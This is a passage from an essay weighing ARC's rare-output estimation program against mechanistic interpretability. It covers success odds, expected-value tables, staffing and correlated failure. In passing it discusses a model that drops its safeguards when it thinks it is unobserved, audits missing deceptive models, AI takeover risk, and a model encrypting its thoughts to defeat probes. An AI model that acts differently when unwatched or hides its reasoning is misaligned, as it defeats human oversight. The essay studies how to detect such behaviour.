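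Korznikov and colleagues' results weaken that reply. Their partly random autoencoders also keep only a few features active at once, and descriptions of their features were nearly as accurate as those for fully trained autoencoders. Features may therefore be easy to describe largely because they are seldom active, whether or not the network uses them. Vaintrob had allowed for this, saying that the finding might be more about what people consider interpretable than about networks.

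The Dallas experiment is better evidence for his position. Lindsey and colleagues identified an intermediate step and correctly predicted what would happen if they replaced it. They learned something about the network, even if nobody needs that knowledge to answer questions about state capitals.

Some of the history of science counts against Vaintrob, though, because a young science can remain immature for a long time. One reader of Nanda's essay, who has worked in neuroscience, wrote that interpretability shares most of the basic problems that have held neuroscience back. Researchers can measure and change every value in an artificial network, but the reader did not think this was enough to overcome those problems.

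Hilton's standard is the right one for a developer choosing a tool. If a linear probe detects harmful prompts better than an autoencoder, the developer should use the probe. Comparisons with simple methods also protect researchers from fooling themselves, as Kantamneni and colleagues discovered. But an explanation that loses such a comparison may still be true and may yet prove useful. ARC's own work was doing badly by that standard when Hilton made the remark in 2024, since the estimation method closest to its theory had just lost to importance sampling.

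Vaintrob gives a good reason to keep funding research that has not yet produced a better tool, but not a reason for a developer to trust an audit based on that research. Darwin could wait for plant breeders to catch up, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to use whatever methods exist at the time.

### Assurance and other uses

Neither rare-output estimation nor mechanistic interpretability can show that a model is safe if the work only half succeeds, because a missed mechanism can make an estimate far too low or cause an audit to find no problems. The developer needs to know how much the analysis left out. Error nodes help a little by showing where an attribution graph fails to match the model, much as a proven bound shows how far an estimate depends on unproved assumptions. But the size of an error node does not reliably indicate danger, since even a small one may contain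 the only trace of a dangerous mechanism.

Partial progress in interpretability and partial progress in estimating rare outputs are useful for different things. Suppose a model drops its safeguards when it concludes that nobody is watching. Investigators who find the mechanism can test it by changing whether the model believes it is being watched, look for its cause in the training data, and check whether a repair worked. They can do this without understanding the rest of the network, but they would not know even roughly how often the mechanism will act.

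An incomplete estimator that covered the same mechanism might help developers compare two versions of the model or raise an alarm, even if the mechanism involved concepts no person could name. But they could not tell from the estimate alone what to repair, and they would have more trouble noticing if it was wrong.

A confirmed mechanism is easier to explain to people outside the company than an unexplained number, but it may not persuade them. One reader of Nanda's essay, who works on controlling untrusted models, doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince others that the model was deceptive. Investigators might still have to catch it doing something wrong.

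## How advocates and critics judge the odds

The less likely either program is to succeed fully, the more its value depends on what partial success would yield. Advocates and critics have given odds for both programs, but rarely for the same outcome.

### The odds for ARC

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano says he thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To succeed, ARC must be able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, using methods that also work on models trained on real-world data. The resulting estimates must be as accurate as ARC is aiming for, even on questions that sampling cannot answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

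He is more confident about parts of this. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding these explanations is tractable for neural networks below 50%. If that chance were 40% (an invented figure), his 10% estimate would imply that ARC has a 25% chance of meeting all three conditions in time if finding the explanations is tractable.

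He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce risk by "a couple percent", for example by cutting the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That is 2% of the risk, or 0.4 percentage points. If the whole reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, full success would lower the risk by an average of four points. He also counts some smaller benefits, so the average must be lower.

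Christiano's figure is only four points, even though he says success would cut takeover risk "by a lot", because he sees ARC as a backup. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. Otherwise, the methods could work in principle, but developers might still implement them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

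One reader disputed the 20–30% figure, arguing that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of scaling further. If so, a backup is worth considerably more than Christiano's figures imply. Another reader questioned the value of success, arguing that a complete account of a model's computation would not show which differences in that computation matter for serving people's purposes. Someone who agreed could accept the 10% figure and still value the bet much less.

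In 2025, Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of ARC's agenda about a 0% chance of success. He had worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had lost faith in the agenda. He was nervous about giving so extreme a number, but explained that the stakes were so high that any larger one would have obliged him to keep working on the project. His estimate may therefore be best read as "too low to act on", and it applies to an earlier version of the plan. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues usually put the chance at 10–20%, which places Christiano's figure at the bottom of their range.

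Matolcsi was more hopeful about a by-product: he saw a decent chance that ARC's research would produce a neat empirical technique, as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders. That is a modest hope, given how autoencoders have performed against simpler tools. He also expected more from mechanistic anomaly detection than from low-probability estimation, so his optimism about half success is mostly not about estimating rare outputs.

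### The odds for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei says Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he gives no probability of meeting that target. He separately forecasts that interpretability, which he compares to an MRI scan, will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and he would "bet strongly" on this happening within five to ten years.

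Neither requires researchers to explain a whole network. At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most. The 2027 target is now close, and the published audits fall well short of it. In the AuditBench comparison, an agent with interpretability tools still found the planted behavior less than half the time on average.

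His forecast is also less reassuring than it sounds, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability. He added that the race is not all-or-nothing, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose models. In effect, he was claiming that the value of interpretability rises steadily with progress.

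Goodfire, whose business is interpretability, is more hopeful about the timing. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the company says it is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools and believes they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use.

Nanda has moved the other way. In September 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

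His team at Google DeepMind wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though it could not rule out success with more time and investment. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone who expects advanced AI to take much longer could accept the team's evidence and still prefer to pursue near-complete reverse-engineering.

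In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives no probability of success and bases his case on the size of the payoff. One sympathetic reader suggested that a research agenda should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labor as well. That standard is lenient and hard to reconcile with the DeepMind team's timeframe of two to five years.

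Only Christiano compares the two directly. He considers ARC's approach "significantly more likely to pan out" than ambitious interpretability, but admits his view is biased. If he has comparable goals and the same deadline in mind, he must put ambitious interpretability's chance of success below 10%.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue from December 2023, Nanda debated two skeptics who considered the field a reasonable bet but doubted that partial explanations would be enough. One of them roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 recovering less than about 98% of its performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform only as well as GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might cover only abilities that the older, less worrying model already had. The skeptic said the numbers needed checking.

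Nanda replied that he thought most of the difference that mattered for safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. On this view, researchers might not have to explain nearly everything. His best example of a component explained on ordinary text was a single attention head in GPT-2 small. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version for 30–40%.

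One skeptic also thought that even if the research went well, its evidence was unlikely to shift the odds against a model being deceptive by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold shift would reassure a developer about as much as a clean result from an audit that catches 90% of dangerous mechanisms.

### How the value of half success changes the ranking

Nanda's high chance and Christiano's 10% could both be true of a single program, because Nanda means a moderately useful result and Christiano means complete success before a deadline. A fair comparison needs both kinds of probability for each program, and a value for each outcome:

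$$E = p_{\text{full}}V_{\text{full}} + p_{\text{half}}V_{\text{half}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the chance of full success and $p_{\text{half}}$ the chance that the program gets only halfway. Complete failure counts as zero.

Suppose that full success is worth 100 for either program. Estimation has a 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of half success, while interpretability has a 4% chance of full success and a 70% chance of half success. These numbers are invented, apart from the 10%, which is Christiano's. The expected values then depend on what half success is worth:

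| Value of half success | Estimation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 25 | 17.5 | 21.5 |

Estimation is the better bet if half success is worth less than 15, and interpretability is better if it is worth more. Two people who agree on all four probabilities could therefore still rank the programs differently, because they may value half success differently.

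Half success may be worth more in interpretability than in estimating rare outputs, because a confirmed mechanism is easier to use by itself than an incomplete estimate. If a half-finished estimator were worth nothing, interpretability would be the more valuable program once its half success was worth about 9.

Partial success could also have negative value, if a developer released a dangerous model because of a low estimate or a clean audit. If it is worth −5 for both programs, estimation scores 8.5 and interpretability 0.5. Interpretability loses more because it is more likely to end up half finished.

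The dispute over ARC's chances matters as much. With Matolcsi's 0% in place of Christiano's 10%, interpretability comes out ahead even if half success is worth nothing. With 20%, the top of the range that Matolcsi reports for his colleagues, half success would have to be worth 40 for interpretability to break even. If the skeptic was right about the ceiling on interpretability's evidence, its full success might be worth 50 instead of 100, which would raise the break-even value of half success from 15 to 20 under the original probabilities.

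Half success could mean a theory that works only on small networks, which would do little for safety by itself, or a by-product that developers could use immediately. A single value for half success averages over these outcomes, so a careful user of the formula would give each its own probability and value.

### Staff and money

Far more people work on interpretability than on estimating rare outputs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people", and Wiblin said it had a handful of researchers five years earlier. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, and Anthropic has also invested in startups in the field.

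ARC is a single nonprofit. Christiano gives no figure for its staff or budget, but he expects it to grow rapidly. In August 2026 it was hiring a chief of staff, whose work would include funding, and an automation lead, whose work would include securing access to models and computing power. Teams inside the large AI companies presumably have much less trouble getting money, models and computing power.

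Interpretability has a longer list of results partly because more people work on it. Suppose the two programs had the same expected value, as at the break-even point above, and 200 people worked on interpretability and 20 on estimation (the second number is invented). Estimation would then have ten times the expected value per person. That average still wouldn't determine which program the next researcher should join, because a newcomer to a small group might find easier problems that nobody has tried, or might find that extra people don't help with the group's one hard problem.

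Christiano believes the safety community undervalues work like ARC's. He says that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. On his figures, each project removes 2% of the remaining risk, so about 35 of them would halve it if their effects were independent. The DeepMind team addresses a different choice, which is what one more interpretability researcher should work on. It thinks that person would usually achieve more by working on safety tasks in modern models than by pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

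### Finding out early

A research program that fails wastes less effort if its researchers can tell that it has failed. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within six to twelve months, or between February and August 2027.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a four-year program has a 10% chance of success and that a test after one year lets researchers recognize half of all failures. Stopping those programs early would cut the average time spent from four years to 2.65 and raise the expected return on each year of work by about half. If the test also led researchers to stop a fifth of the programs that would have succeeded, the chance of success would fall to 8%, but the return per year would still be about a quarter higher than without the test. These gains assume that the researchers have something useful to do next.

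ARC's nearest milestone is to explain the small AlgZoo networks. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed and surprised by a method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. He and Christiano disagree widely about the odds, but much the same result would encourage both.

Claims of success are easier to judge when everyone knows the criteria in advance. One reader told Christiano that their own tool already calculates the AlgoZoo models' accuracy from the weights, but the code was private, so other researchers could not check the claim. Christiano says ARC has a fairly precise sense of what it means by "explain", which should help.

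Ambitious interpretability gives slower feedback than pragmatic work. If every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, researchers can't tell from another year of zeros whether the program is failing or just young. Weaker tests show progress, but success on them may not lead to a full account of the model. Similarly, in the first six months after sparse autoencoders attracted attention, the DeepMind team learned little about whether the technique could make a model's internal values fully interpretable. A pragmatic project usually has a practical task from the start, so its researchers can drop a bad method sooner.

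### Whether the bets fail together

ARC's agenda and ambitious interpretability both require that networks have explanations and that researchers can find them with the resources they have. If either condition is false, both programs fail, so funding one does not insure against the failure of the other.

The chance that at least one program fully succeeds depends on whether their successes are linked. With invented odds of 10% for ARC and 4% for ambitious interpretability, that chance would be 13.6% if the two were independent. If ambitious interpretability could succeed only when ARC did, it would add nothing to the chance, which would stay at 10%.

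The truth probably lies between these, depending on how demanding the shared requirement is. If there is a 40% chance that explanations are tractable to find, and the programs are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13%, almost as high as if they were fully independent. If the shared requirement has only a 12% chance of being met, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 10.7%. Learning that ARC had failed would lower the chance for ambitious interpretability from 4% to 3.3% in the first case, and to 0.7% in the second.

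Pragmatic interpretability is a better complement to ARC's work, because a probe or an audit can be useful even if nobody ever explains a whole network. But if Christiano is right, it could still fail along with other existing safety methods.

One reader of Gao's essay suggested that a sufficiently capable model could in effect encrypt its thoughts. Probes and circuit analysis would then both fail on the finished network. ARC's plan to monitor training might avoid this problem, but ARC has not shown that the plan works for a language model.

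Pragmatic interpretability therefore helps most when existing methods can still work and developers need to apply them better, while ARC's full success would matter most after those methods had stopped working. A half-finished estimator would be a poor backup at that point, because developers would have few other ways to check its estimates.
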